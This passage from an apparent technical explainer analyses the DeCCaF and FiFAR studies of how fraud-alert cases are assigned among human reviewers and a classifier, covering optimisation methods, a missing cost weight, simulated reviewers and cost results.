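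The prices themselves become meaningful when the classifier can also take cases and the reviewers have upper limits. Suppose the classifier is 80% likely to be right on case 1 and 55% on case 2. It has unlimited capacity, so its price is 0. Sending case 1 to Ben now requires v₂ to be at most 0.05, and sending case 2 to Ana requires v₁ to be at most 0.40. With the earlier conditions, these bounds put v₁ between 0.05 and 0.40 and v₂ between 0 and 0.05.

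These are shadow prices, which measure how much one more slot would add to the total. A second slot for Ana would add 0.05, and losing her only slot would subtract 0.40. A second slot for Ben would add nothing, and losing his only slot would subtract 0.05. A manager could use these figures to decide whose overtime is worth paying for or whose absence needs cover. With upper limits, a shadow price can't be negative, because a slot can stay empty. It is 0 for a reviewer who already has unused slots. With exact quotas, it can be negative, as it would be for Ben when he has to take a case that the model decides better.

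Shadow prices are also the fees that would keep each reviewer within their limit in a fee-based system. Such fees suit only one mix of cases and one roster, as noted in the first section, but the assignment program in effect recalculates them for each batch. A firm that can't wait for a batch to fill could apply yesterday's shadow prices to each case as it arrives, but if Ana's shadow price was too low for today's cases, her slots would run out early.

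### Solving the program

A batch of 5,000 cases and a team of nine gives 5,000 × 11 = 55,000 yes-or-no variables, too many for a computer to try every combination. Alves and colleagues used CP-SAT, a free solver in Google's OR-Tools software.

CP-SAT combines constraint programming with methods for satisfiability problems, where the goal is to determine whether a set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of logical conditions. It makes a tentative choice and works out the consequences. For example, if Ana has one slot and takes case 1, she can't take case 2. When choices lead to a contradiction, the solver records why, so that it can avoid other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

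The solver also keeps track of the best assignment found so far and an upper bound on the total that any assignment could reach. In the two-case example, giving each case its best reviewer and ignoring the limits yields a bound of 1.85. That assignment would give Ana both cases, which exceeds her limit, so the solver can lower the bound to 1.80. Once it finds an assignment with that total, it has proved that no better one exists.

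A firm can set a time limit for the search. If time runs out before CP-SAT has proved an assignment optimal, it returns the best one it has found, if any, along with the bound. That assignment respects the workload limits but may not be optimal. If its total is 3,950 and the bound is 3,952, a longer search could add at most 2, while a bound of 4,100 would be a reason to let the solver run longer. CP-SAT calculates with whole numbers, so it has to scale and round the probabilities, but the rounding is tiny compared with the errors in the estimates.

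The published program doesn't require a solver for yes-or-no problems, though, because it has the form of a transportation problem. In a transportation problem, a company ships goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost, given each warehouse's stock and each shop's demand. Here each case is a shipment of one unit, and each reviewer can receive Hⱼ units.

Linear programming can solve transportation problems exactly. It lets each Aᵢⱼ be any number from 0 to 1, which makes the problem much easier but could split a case between Ana and Ben. When the limits are whole numbers, though, at least one best solution always gives each case to a single reviewer.

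To see why, suppose that Ana and Ben each have half of case 1 and half of case 2. The total is (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 1.65. Moving a share of case 1 from Ana to Ben, and the same share of case 2 from Ben to Ana, leaves both workloads unchanged. For each unit moved, the total changes by −0.90 + 0.85 + 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.30. Moving half a unit gives all of case 1 to Ben and all of case 2 to Ana, and raises the total to 1.80. If the change had been negative, moving the shares in the opposite direction would have raised the total.

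The argument works for any number of cases and reviewers. If Ana has part of a case and her quota is a whole number, she must also have part of at least one other case. Someone else has another part of that case, and also part of a different one, and the chain eventually returns to a reviewer already in it. We can shift equal shares around this loop in at least one direction without lowering the total, until at least one fraction becomes 0 or 1. Repeating this removes all the fractions. With upper limits, a chain may instead end at two decision-makers with room to spare, and shifting shares along it has the same effect.

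The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, ends at a whole-number solution in problems like this one. Some other algorithms can return a blend of two equally good assignments and then need a final step to pick one. Linear programming also provides the shadow prices. CP-SAT doesn't, so a firm using it would have to estimate them by changing a limit and solving the problem again.

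### Which extra rules make the problem harder

A fraud team can add many rules without losing the whole-number guarantee. If Ben can't review applications from his own branch, the team removes those pairs from the table. It can also set minimum workloads. If each case belongs to only one type, it can set separate limits for each type, such as at most 20 business accounts within Ana's total of 60. It can also limit the whole team's total in addition to each person's.

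When review times differ, linear programming is no longer guaranteed to assign whole cases. Suppose Ana has 60 minutes left and two cases would take her 40 minutes each. Linear programming may give her one case and half of the other, but someone has to finish the second case. Setting limits in minutes turns the program into the generalised assignment problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large example quickly.

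In large batches, splitting cases between decision-makers often does little damage. A linear program always has a best solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints. With 4,000 cases, each adding one constraint, and nine workload limits measured in minutes, such a solution has at most 4,009 nonzero entries in A. Each case uses at least one, so at most nine cases can be split. The firm could give those cases to the classifier and lose little.

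Other rules add yes-or-no choices that rounding can't handle so easily. A manager might want Ben to take either no cases or at least 20. Several applications from the same address might have to go to one reviewer. A bank might also cap the expected number of older applicants that the system wrongly rejects. This adds only one constraint, but the linear program could then split some cases, and rounding could break the cap.

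The program can easily require two reviewers for a case, but the value of their joint decision isn't the sum of their separate probabilities. It depends on how the firm settles disagreements and on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes, which can't be learned from data with only one recorded decision per case.

CP-SAT can directly handle the whole-number and yes-or-no rules in this list, which is a good reason to choose it for a system that will grow. DeCCaF's published experiments don't need that flexibility.

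### The missing cost weight

Alves and colleagues describe the program as minimising the cost of errors across the whole batch. Their published equations don't quite do that. The previous section showed that the expected cost of a decision is w × (1 − weighted probability of being right), where w = p + λ(1 − p) and p is the probability of fraud. Write Qᵢ for the weighted probability that the chosen decision-maker is right on case i. The expected cost of a batch is then

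Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − Qᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ − Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ.

The assignment doesn't affect Σᵢ wᵢ, so minimising cost means maximising Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ. The published program maximises Σᵢ Qᵢ.

Cost weighting applies in training but not in assignment. It in effect makes costly cases more common in training, but the day's batch comes from the ordinary distribution, and the assignment program's sum counts each case once, whatever its cost.

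Suppose λ = 0.057 and a reviewer can take only one of two applications. Case A has a 2% chance of being fraudulent and case B a 50% chance. The reviewer is wrong 10% of the time on cases like A, whether the application is honest or fraudulent, and 1% of the time on cases like B. Without review, the classifier would accept A and reject B.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of fraud, p | 0.02 | 0.50 |
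| Cost weight, w | 0.076 | 0.529 |
| Classifier's weighted probability of being right | 0.736 | 0.946 |
| Reviewer's weighted probability of being right | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Gain in weighted probability from review | 0.164 | 0.044 |
| Expected cost saved by review | 0.012 | 0.023 |

The program sends A to the reviewer because 0.164 is larger than 0.044, but reviewing B would reduce the expected cost by almost twice as much. The expected cost of the two decisions together is 0.036 if the reviewer takes A and 0.025 if the reviewer takes B, so the program's choice makes it about 43% higher.

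The weight does not affect in-order assignment, which compares options only within each case. Omitting it therefore affects only joint assignment, where the omission could reduce the benefit of considering the whole batch.

The harm depends on λ and on which cases reach the assignment step. When all errors cost the same, w is 1 for every case and the program is correct. Otherwise w ranges from λ, for a case that is certainly legitimate, to 1, for a certain fraud. At λ = 0.057, one case's w can be at most 17.5 times another's. Alves and colleagues also tested λ = 0.0114 and λ = 0.285, where the maximum ratios are about 88 and 3.5.

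In the DeCCaF experiments, w probably varied less than this, because the alert model had already screened out the applications that looked safest. In the scenarios with the stricter alert threshold, only applications with a score above about 0.051 became alerts, so case A would not have been included if the scores were accurate. But w is still about five times as large for an application with a 50% chance of fraud as for one that just reaches the threshold.

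The repair is to multiply each row of the table P by that case's w before solving the program. No new model is needed, because w follows from s, the fraud probability that the cost-weighted classifier already produces:

w = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)s).

For case B, s is 0.946 and the formula gives 0.529. The repaired program is still a transportation problem, so the same methods solve it. Alves and colleagues had not needed this repair in the *FiFAR* experiments because they minimised predicted cost directly.

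The repaired program also gives shadow prices in units of cost. When cases A and B compete for one slot, a second slot would save 0.012 of a missed fraud. If a missed fraud costs the bank $5,000, the bank should pay up to about $60 for the extra review. In the unrepaired program, the second slot's shadow price would be 0.044, which doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of money.

The weight w has to be estimated from the classifier's output, and when that output is close to 1, indicating fraud, a small error in it changes w a lot. At λ = 0.057, an output of 0.90 gives a w of 0.377, and an output of 0.95 gives 0.547, which is 45% higher. An error of about 5 percentage points in the output is realistic, since Alves and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 4.8 points for the classifier at this cost ratio, under the stricter alert threshold. The repair is right in principle, but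 only an experiment can show how much it would save with estimates this rough.

Later systems that keep this assignment step may have the same problem. *Uncertainty Aware Systems for HAIC*, a thesis on human-AI collaboration, also uses constraint programming to give each decision-maker the cases they are most likely to classify correctly, including when errors differ in cost. If it sums cost-weighted probabilities without w, its assignments will be distorted in the same way.

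All of this follows from the published equations, but the code used in the experiments may differ from them. Alves and colleagues released that code with the trained models, the simulated decisions and the capacity limits. According to their instructions, run_alert.py runs the deferral experiments, so the objective in that script would show whether the experiments left out the weight w. If they did, anyone could rerun them with w included and measure the difference.

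## DeCCaF's test on simulated fraud alerts

Measuring the cost of an assignment requires knowing whether each application was fraudulent and what every reviewer would have decided about it. No sizeable public dataset contains both, so Alves and colleagues took a public set of bank account applications with fraud labels and simulated the reviewers.

### The applications and the alerts

The applications come from *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022), which started with real online applications to a large consumer bank. Some applicants had stolen or invented an identity to run up the new account's credit line. To protect the honest applicants, Jesus and colleagues added noise to the records and trained a generative adversarial network on the noisy records. This kind of neural network learns to produce artificial records that resemble the originals.

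The dataset holds one million artificial applications over eight months. Each has thirty features, such as employment status, whether the phone number is valid, and how often people in the same postcode area apply. About 1.1% are fraudulent, and the monthly share ranges from 0.85% to 1.5% and is higher in the later months. The selective labels problem is mild because the bank had turned people away beforehand only on regulatory or business grounds, such as being under 18. Jesus and colleagues warn against using models trained on these data in real fraud detection, because fraud changes quickly and differs between settings.

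As in many fraud departments, the analysts in the test see only alerts. Alves and colleagues trained an alert model on the first three months and set its threshold on the fourth. One version flags 5% of legitimate applications and the other 15%, which the paper calls alert rates. The history of past reviews came from alerts in months four to seven. Alves and colleagues trained the classifier and the reviewer models on months four to six, chose their settings using month seven, and tested on month eight.

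The share of fraudulent alerts rose over that time. At the 5% alert rate, about 11% of the alerts in the analysts' records were fraudulent, compared with 16% in the test month. The second figure follows from the published costs. Rejecting every alert costs λ for each legitimate one, and at λ = 0.057 it cost 4.79 per 100 alerts, so 84 of every 100 were legitimate. DeCCaF therefore had the realistic handicap of working with estimates from a period with less fraud.

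### Where the cost ratio comes from

Jesus and colleagues measure a model by the share of fraud it catches while flagging 5% of legitimate applications. They say clients typically impose this limit because each false alarm may lose a customer. They don't give the cost of a false alarm or a missed fraud, so Alves and colleagues asked which ratio of the two would make the 5% limit the lowest-cost policy.

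The threshold rule from the first section can be rearranged as λ = t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. Their alert model reached the 5% limit at t = 0.050969, which makes λ 0.054, not the 0.057 they state. They may have converted the threshold twice, since applying the formula again to 0.054 gives 0.057. The error hardly affects the experiments, because they also used values five times smaller and five times larger than 0.057 (0.0114 and 0.285).

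Those two values are less well founded. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that under either one, the 5% limit would no longer be the right target for the alert model, so the scenarios aren't strictly comparable. Two alert rates and three cost ratios make six scenarios.

Because λ is derived from the alert threshold, nearly every alert at the 5% rate has a fraud probability above the point where rejection has the lower expected loss, if the alert model's scores are accurate. A classifier can then improve on rejecting every alert only by learning something from the later months that the alert model missed.

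### How the simulated reviewers make mistakes

Each synthetic reviewer starts from the true label and gets it wrong with a probability that depends on the application. The formula first condenses the application into a single number for that reviewer:

z = (w · x̄ + w_M M) / √(w · w + w_M²).

Here x̄ is the list of features, rescaled so that all have a similar range, and M is the alert model's score. The vector w contains the reviewer's weight for each feature, and w_M is the weight on the score. The two error probabilities are then

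- P(reject | legitimate) = σ(β₀ − αz)
- P(accept | fraudulent) = σ(β₁ + αz)

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns any number into a probability.

A low z makes the reviewer more likely to reject an application. With α = 4, β₀ = −1 and β₁ = −1.8, a reviewer rejects 27% of legitimate applications and misses 14% of fraudulent ones when z is 0. These rates are 55% and 5% when z is −0.3, and 10% and 35% when z is 0.3.

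The weights determine which applications each reviewer is inclined to reject. Alves and colleagues set each ordinary feature weight to zero with 70% probability and otherwise drew it from a standard normal distribution, so one reviewer might react to income and another to the phone number. They drew w_M from a distribution centred on −2, which makes every reviewer more likely to reject when the alert score is high. The weight on age is close to −1 for everyone, so all nine are harsher on older applicants, although the paper doesn't study fairness.

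The parameter α sets how strongly the application influences a reviewer's errors. At α = 0, a reviewer would have the same error rates on every application, and at a very large α, the reviewer's decision on each application would be certain. Alves and colleagues drew values close to 4, so errors depend partly on the application and partly on chance.

β₀ and β₁ set the overall rates of wrongful rejection and missed fraud. To choose them, the researchers drew a target misclassification cost for each reviewer from a normal distribution centred on the classifier's cost. They lowered any target above 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert, reasoning that a bank wouldn't employ someone who did little better than rejecting everything. They then drew a miss rate at random, calculated the wrongful rejection rate that would give the target cost, and searched for the β values that produced both rates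 in month seven.

At the 5% alert rate and λ = 0.057, the classifier costs nearly as much as rejecting everything. Judging by the test-month costs, about nine draws in ten would have exceeded the ceiling, so most of that team probably had almost the same target cost, well below the classifier's. They probably differed mainly in which errors they made and on which applications. In their records, they wrongly rejected 28% of legitimate alerts on average and missed 17% of the fraud.

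Earlier simulations were much cruder. Mozannar and Sontag's simulated expert, for example, was perfect on some classes of image and guessed on the rest. The new formula makes errors depend on many features at once, but in it, anything that makes a reviewer more likely to reject an honest applicant also makes that reviewer less likely to miss a fraud. No value of z can therefore represent a common kind of difficulty, where an application raises both risks at once, as a real one with contradictory details might.

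### Workloads and rival methods

For each scenario, Alves and colleagues created one team of nine reviewers. They assigned each past alert to a randomly chosen reviewer, which gave each reviewer about 2,900 decisions, and repeated this five times to get five training histories.

The test also used five sets of workload limits. In one, the nine reviewers and the classifier each take 10% of the test alerts. In the other four, each share is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Combining the five histories with the five sets of limits gives 25 test variations per scenario.

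The test compared DeCCaF with four baselines. The strongest in theory was the one-vs-all method of Verma and colleagues, which Alves and colleagues adapted to cost weights and combined with in-order assignment. Another assigned alerts at random while filling the same quotas. The other two used no human reviewers. In one, the classifier decided every alert, and in the other, the system rejected every alert.

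### What the decisions cost

The table shows the average misclassification cost per 100 alerts. Costs are comparable within a row but not between rows, since λ and the mix of alerts vary.

| Alert rate | λ | Reject all | Classifier alone | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
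| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF has the lowest average cost in every row. At λ = 0.057 and the 5% alert rate, its cost per 100 alerts is 0.23 lower than one-vs-all's, which is equivalent to about four wrongful rejections or a quarter of a missed fraud.

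About half of DeCCaF's saving over the classifier in that row comes simply from having people decide, since random assignment already lowers the cost from 4.58 to 4.0. The figures leave out the cost of employing the reviewers. If a missed fraud costs the bank $5,000, DeCCaF's full saving over the classifier is roughly $66 per alert that a person reviews, which would pay for a fairly short review but perhaps not a long investigation.

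In the abstract, Alves and colleagues give an average cost reduction of 8.4%, without naming the baseline. The table yields these reductions:

| Compared with | 5% alert rate, λ = 0.057 | Average of six scenarios | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-vs-all | 6.3% | 8.8% | 6.0% to 14.9% |
| Random | 15.0% | 12.6% | 1.3% to 19.2% |
| Classifier alone | 25.8% | 25.4% | 17.7% to 30.8% |
| Reject all | 29.0% | 42.5% | 17.7% to 81.6% |

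The stated figure must refer to one-vs-all, and rounding in the published costs is enough to explain the gap between 8.4% and 8.8%.

One-vs-all is a weaker baseline than its role in the test suggests, because it had a lower average cost than random assignment in only three of the six scenarios. At the 15% alert rate and λ = 0.057, its average cost was 3.55, compared with 3.5 for random assignment. Comparing DeCCaF with random assignment is therefore at least as informative as comparing it with one-vs-all.

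These costs cover only alerts. At the 5% alert rate, the alert model caught 52.1% of the fraud in months four to eight, and the bank would have accepted the remaining fraud without review. That adds about 15 missed frauds per 100 alerts, each with a cost of 1. Including them in both methods' costs shrinks DeCCaF's advantage over one-vs-all from 6.3% to a little over 1%. The assignment method can only work with the alerts it receives, so a bank with such an alert model might gain more by improving that model.

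### The lowest cost ratio

Alves and colleagues also counted how many of the 25 variations DeCCaF won against each alternative. It beat one-vs-all in 76% to 100% of them in five scenarios. In the sixth, with a 5% alert rate and λ = 0.0114, it beat one-vs-all in 13 of 25 and random assignment in 14 of 25, about what chance would produce. It still beat the classifier in 22 of 25.

At this cost ratio, a missed fraud counts as much as 88 wrongful rejections. The simulated analysts missed fraud in only about 0.3% of their decisions, or roughly nine cases each. Those cases carry about half the total weight of all errors in the records, so neither reviewer model had many examples of the most heavily weighted errors to learn from.

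The models' ROC-AUC scores were correspondingly poor. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen correct decision above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50. At λ = 0.0114, both methods scored below 0.50 at both alert rates when predicting whether a reviewer would be right. The classifier scored 0.70 at the lower alert rate and 0.76 at the higher one when distinguishing fraudulent from legitimate applications.

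Yet DeCCaF's largest percentage gain over one-vs-all, 14.9%, came at this same cost ratio, at the 15% alert rate. Alves and colleagues point out that a system can still gain by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Under random assignment, the classifier's tenth of the alerts accounts for about 0.11 of a total cost of 0.87. DeCCaF saved 0.13, so even if the classifier made no errors on its tenth, the saving would fall slightly short unless those alerts were also ones that people would have handled worse than average.

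The ranking score may also be the wrong measure, because it compares different cases decided by one reviewer, while the assignment depends largely on how well different reviewers would decide the same case. If a model overestimates every reviewer's chance of deciding an application correctly by 20 percentage points, its ranking of cases gets worse, but its comparison of Ana with Ben on that application doesn't change. A better check would compare the estimated differences between reviewers with the true differences, which can be calculated exactly from the simulation's formula. Researchers could also use the formula to calculate the best possible assignment. None of the four baselines is that assignment, so the results don't show how much of the possible saving DeCCaF achieved.

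### What produced the gain over one-vs-all

Alves and colleagues conclude that modelling the reviewers jointly helps. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the gain could also have come from assigning the alerts jointly, which the one-vs-all baseline didn't do.

The models' ranking and calibration results only modestly support joint modelling. DeCCaF's average ranking score was higher in almost every scenario, but the error bars consistently overlapped. Its estimates were better calibrated at λ = 0.057 and worse calibrated at λ = 0.285. It still had the lower cost at both alert rates when λ = 0.285, so better calibration can't explain that advantage.

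The workload quotas put a method that assigns alerts in order at a disadvantage. The ten quotas added up to the number of alerts, so the choice of decision-maker narrowed as the slots filled, and the last alert had to go to whoever had a slot left. In a working system, the classifier can always take another case, but the experiment removed that option.

In the *FiFAR* experiments, joint assignment alone saved about 10% with analysts who relied heavily on the model's score, but almost nothing with mixed teams. DeCCaF's simulated analysts all give the alert score a large weight, typically larger than any single feature's. The assignment step alone could therefore plausibly have produced a gain of 8% or 9%, even if the program left out the cost weight w and so did worse than it could have.

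Two more runs would separate the causes. One would assign DeCCaF's estimates in order, and the other would assign the one-vs-all estimates jointly.

Alves and colleagues reran the comparison at λ = 0.057 with smaller training samples. Both methods got considerably worse, and DeCCaF remained level with one-vs-all or ahead of it. A shared model should help most when each reviewer's record is short, so if joint modelling were the main cause, the gap should widen as the samples shrink. Alves and colleagues don't claim that it did, only that DeCCaF stayed level or ahead, which either cause could explain.

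### One team per scenario

The paper treats the 25 variations in a scenario as independent trials. Its significance test calculates how likely a method would be to win that many of the 25 by chance. But all 25 use the same nine reviewers, classifier and month of alerts. They differ only in who happened to review which past alert and in the size of the quotas. If the team happens to suit DeCCaF, DeCCaF therefore has that advantage in all 25 variations.

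With only five training histories per scenario, the number of independent trials is probably closer to five than 25. The chance of a method winning all five by luck is 1 in 32, or 1 in 16 if either method could have been the winner, so the result is much weaker evidence than 25 wins out of 25. The confidence intervals have the same weakness. Alves and colleagues caution that the intervals may be unreliable because 25 is a small number, but running more variations with the same team wouldn't help much.

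The agreement between scenarios is more persuasive, since DeCCaF had the lower average cost in all six. But to keep the scenarios comparable, the researchers gave the nine reviewers the same feature weights every time and changed only their overall error rates, so the whole study tests just one set of nine ways of reading an application. Simulating a few dozen new sets would take little effort and would show how often DeCCaF fails to lower a team's average cost.

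### Reviewer time was never scarce

The classifier's share was also about a tenth, so people had to decide about 90% of the alerts in every run. The four uneven sets of limits moved work between reviewers but barely changed the total. The test therefore doesn't show how the cost changes when the team can handle only half or a tenth of the alerts. In *FiFAR*, Alves and colleagues did vary the share of cases that people review.

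When people review nearly every alert, the main problem is matching alerts to reviewers, and errors that affect every reviewer's estimate equally do little harm. With a smaller team that could take only one alert in ten, the system would have to find the alerts where any review is worth the most. That requires comparing alerts with each other, which the ranking scores did poorly at the lowest cost ratio. Leaving out the cost weight also does the most damage to these comparisons. DeCCaF's advantage could shrink under those conditions, or it could grow, because a badly chosen review wastes more when reviews are few.

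The test also doesn't cover daily limits. The quotas are shares of the whole test set, and the dataset records only the month of each application, so realistic daily peaks can't be derived from it.

### When the best reviewers look worse

Alves and colleagues worry that a system like DeCCaF would make firms' routine evaluations of analysts' performance unfair, because it may give the hardest cases to the most skilled analysts. Random assignment gives every analyst a similar mix of cases.

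Suppose half of the alerts are easy and half are hard. Ana decides 98% of the easy ones and 85% of the hard ones correctly, and Ben decides 96% and 60% correctly. With random assignment, Ana's accuracy is 91.5% and Ben's is 78%. If each can take half of the alerts, the best division gives Ana all the hard ones and Ben all the easy ones. The team's accuracy rises from about 85% to 90.5%, but Ana's falls to 85% while Ben's rises to 96%. A manager who pays bonuses based on accuracy would reward Ben, although Ana is better at both kinds of alert and accounts for most of the improvement.

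Assigning occasional cases at random, as Alves and colleagues suggest, would let managers compare reviewers fairly. In this example, about 55 random cases each would be enough to make the expected difference between Ana and Ben twice its standard error. Judging how well they catch fraud would take many more, because at the 5% alert rate only about one alert in six is fraudulent. Ben would also have to decide some hard cases that Ana would have handled better, so the bank's decisions would be somewhat less accurate.

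## The FiFAR benchmark of reviewer capacity, absence and skill

In DeCCaF's test, people decided about 90% of the alerts in every run. A year earlier, in the *FiFAR* study, Alves and colleagues had tested three assignment methods in 300 scenarios, varying how many cases people could take, how many reviewers were absent and what kind of reviewers made up the team.

Alves and colleagues simulated the reviewers because they knew of only two suitable public datasets of real decisions, and both were small. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets that 170 crowd workers labelled for hate speech or offensive language, with each worker labelling about 87. FiFAR (Financial Fraud Alert Review) has 50 synthetic analysts and, according to the notes released with the data, records what each would decide on all one million applications in the bank account dataset.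 The assignment methods learn from only one decision per application, and the full record is used to calculate what their assignments would have cost.

### Four kinds of analyst

The analysts err according to the formula that the DeCCaF test later reused, and they belong to four groups:

- standard analysts, who rely on the fraud model's score and about twelve features, and are on average as biased against older applicants as the model is;
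- model-agreeing analysts, who follow the score much more closely;
- sparse analysts, who rely on fewer features;
- unfair analysts, who are more likely to reject honest older applicants.

All four groups catch similar shares of fraud and wrongly reject similar shares of honest applicants, and each includes analysts of varying ability. Differences between the groups' results should therefore come mostly from which cases the analysts get wrong rather than how many.

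The published results combine the following settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 250 or 5,000 applications |
| Deferral rate | 20% or 50% |
| Absence | nobody, or half the analysts in each batch |
| Workloads | equal, or varying around the average with a standard deviation of 20% |
| Team | all four groups together, or one group alone |

Mixed teams were tested in all sixteen combinations of the first four settings. For single groups, the published results cover only full attendance and equal workloads.

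Some of these settings matter less than they seem to. In a batch of 250 with a 20% deferral rate, 50 analysts share 50 reviews, an average of one each. Uneven workloads would have a standard deviation of 0.2, so after rounding to the nearest whole case, almost 99% of the analysts would still have exactly one. Absence may not reduce the total number of reviews either. The 2023 paper divides the team's quota by the number of analysts without specifying whether that includes absent ones. The software for the later version divides by the number available, so those present take on their absent colleagues' work. If the 2023 experiments did the same, the absence setting tested the effect of having fewer analysts to choose from for the same number of reviews.

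### Three ways to hand out the same cases

All three methods begin by ranking the batch by the model's fraud score. The system rejects the top 5% automatically. People take the next applications down the ranking until they have no capacity left, and the system accepts the rest. At a deferral rate of 20%, people see applications from the 5% mark to the 25% mark, and at 50% they see those from the 5% mark to the 55% mark. They never see the highest-scoring applications, so they can improve on the model mainly by catching fraud that it would have accepted.

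The methods differ only in who gets each case. Plain rejection learning assigns the deferred cases at random. The other two predict the cost of each analyst's decision and try to keep the total low, one by assigning cases in order and the other by assigning the whole batch jointly with integer linear programming.

To predict costs, Alves and colleagues trained one model on the features and the analyst's identity. It estimates the probabilities of four outcomes: a false positive, a false negative, a correct rejection and a correct acceptance. The predicted cost of giving a case to an analyst is then

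λ × P(false positive) + P(false negative).

Here λ is 0.054. Both probabilities take into account how likely the application is to be fraudulent, so the program can add up the costs of different applications without the extra weight w that DeCCaF's probabilities need. A firm that changes λ can also keep the trained model and recalculate the costs.

However, this objective depends heavily on the probability of a missed fraud, which is hard to estimate because missed frauds are rare. Misestimating that probability by one percentage point changes the predicted cost as much as misestimating the probability of a false positive by almost 19 points.

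### Where random assignment won

Costs in the benchmark are total misclassification costs for the test month. The model alone had a cost of 918. The table gives results for batches of 5,000 with full attendance and equal workloads.

| Team | Deferral rate | Random | In-order | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 20% | 752 | 778 | 782 |
| Mixed | 50% | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 20% | 739 | 773 | 773 |
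| Standard | 50% | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Model-agreeing | 20% | 816 | 875 | 808 |
| Model-agreeing | 50% | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Sparse | 20% | 752 | 767 | 738 |
| Sparse | 50% | 764 | 758 | 737 |
| Unfair | 20% | 724 | 726 | 711 |
| Unfair | 50% | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Every combination of people and model in the table cost less than the model alone. In all sixteen settings with mixed teams, though, random assignment cost less than both methods that modelled the analysts and chose reviewers by predicted cost. Its cost ranged from 746 to 768, compared with 773 to 790 for in-order assignment and 765 to 789 for joint assignment. On average, random assignment cut the model's cost by about 18%.

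Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds, whether caught or missed, for the model to estimate each analyst's errors well. This is plausible because even if every fraud in the three training months had reached an analyst, each of the 50 would have seen only about 80. They also report that their two methods mostly reduced wrongful rejections, while catching less fraud. A model that can predict which analysts reject honest applicants, but not which ones miss fraud, would have this effect because it would favour lenient analysts.

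Suppose an application has a 3% chance of being fraudulent. One analyst rejects 10% of such applications when they are legitimate and misses 20% of the frauds, for an expected cost of 0.011. A second analyst rejects only 4% of the legitimate ones but misses 60% of the frauds, for an expected cost of 0.020. If the model has learned the two rejection rates but estimates that both analysts miss 40% of frauds, it predicts a cost of 0.017 for the first analyst and 0.014 for the second. The case then goes to the second analyst, whose actual expected cost is about 80% higher.

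A shortage of fraud can't be the whole explanation, since fraud was just as rare in the applications that the other groups reviewed. Joint assignment still beat random assignment by 3 to 35 points in all twelve settings with model-agreeing, sparse or unfair analysts, but it lost by 34 to 46 points in all four settings with standard analysts. Alves and colleagues think such analysts are easier to model. Real analysts could resemble any of these groups, so a firm can't assume that a model of its reviewers will beat random assignment.

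### What joint assignment added

With mixed teams, assigning the whole batch jointly was on average only slightly better than assigning applications in order, but the difference varied with the deferral rate and absences. When people reviewed half of the applications and nobody was absent, joint assignment averaged 767 and in-order assignment 782, where lower is better. With half the analysts absent at the same deferral rate, joint assignment was slightly worse, at 782 against 777. At a deferral rate of 20%, the two were within about three points of each other on average, whether or not anyone was absent.

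With unfair analysts, joint assignment was better in all four settings, by 7 to 30 points. Its advantage with unfair and sparse analysts was larger in batches of 5,000 than in batches of 250. For sparse analysts at a 20% deferral rate, it grew from 15 points to 29. One would expect this if the predictions are reasonably good, because a larger batch allows more useful exchanges between analysts.

The largest gap between joint and in-order assignment was 121 points, with model-agreeing analysts, batches of 5,000 and a 50% deferral rate. Most of that gap reflects an unusually poor result for in-order assignment with this group. Its cost was 905, close to the cost of using no reviewers at all. Random assignment, which ignores everything known about the analysts, had a cost of 814, only 30 points more than joint assignment. A firm that now assigns cases at random should therefore expect the smaller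 saving.

### What more reviewing time bought

With mixed teams and random assignment, raising the share of cases deferred to people from 20% to 50% lowered the average cost from 757 to 754, a change well within the variation between runs. The dataset averages 125,000 applications a month, so the increase means tens of thousands of extra reviews, which together reduced the cost by the equivalent of about three missed frauds.

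The extra cases come from further down the ranking, where fraud is rare. Suppose an application has a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent. Accepting it without review has an expected cost of 0.002. An analyst who catches 70% of fraud would reduce that by 0.0014, but would also reject some honest applicants, each at a cost of 0.054. Even if the analyst's time is free, review lowers the expected cost only if the analyst wrongly rejects fewer than about 2.6% of honest applicants like this one.

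The random and in-order methods can't avoid such reviews because they keep assigning cases until every slot is full. The capacity matrix sets upper limits, but the deferral rate effectively fixes how many cases analysts decide. A method that compared each analyst's predicted cost with the model's could leave slots empty when no analyst was likely to improve on the automatic decision.

Joint assignment made better use of the extra time, at least with some teams. With model-agreeing analysts, its cost fell by 24 to 27 points, while random assignment gained almost nothing. With unfair analysts, its cost fell by 27 to 29 points, about twice the gain from random assignment. This is probably because reviewing low-risk applications helps only if the reviewers seldom reject honest applicants, and these methods were better at finding such reviewers than at finding those who catch fraud. With standard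 analysts, whom the model predicted poorly, the extra time changed the cost of joint assignment by only a few points in either direction.

For a mixed team with no analysts absent, the higher deferral rate lowered the cost of joint assignment by about 16 points. With half the team absent, this gain disappeared. At a 20% deferral rate, absence made no clear difference to joint assignment, which gained little from choosing between analysts even when all were present. Alves and colleagues cite this interaction between absence and deferral rate as a reason to test systems under many conditions.

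With mixed teams, the average cost of both random and joint assignment differed by less than three points between equal and uneven workload limits. Small differences in workload limits therefore seem harmless in this simulation, although their standard deviation of 20% is small compared with the variation in a team where some people work half days.

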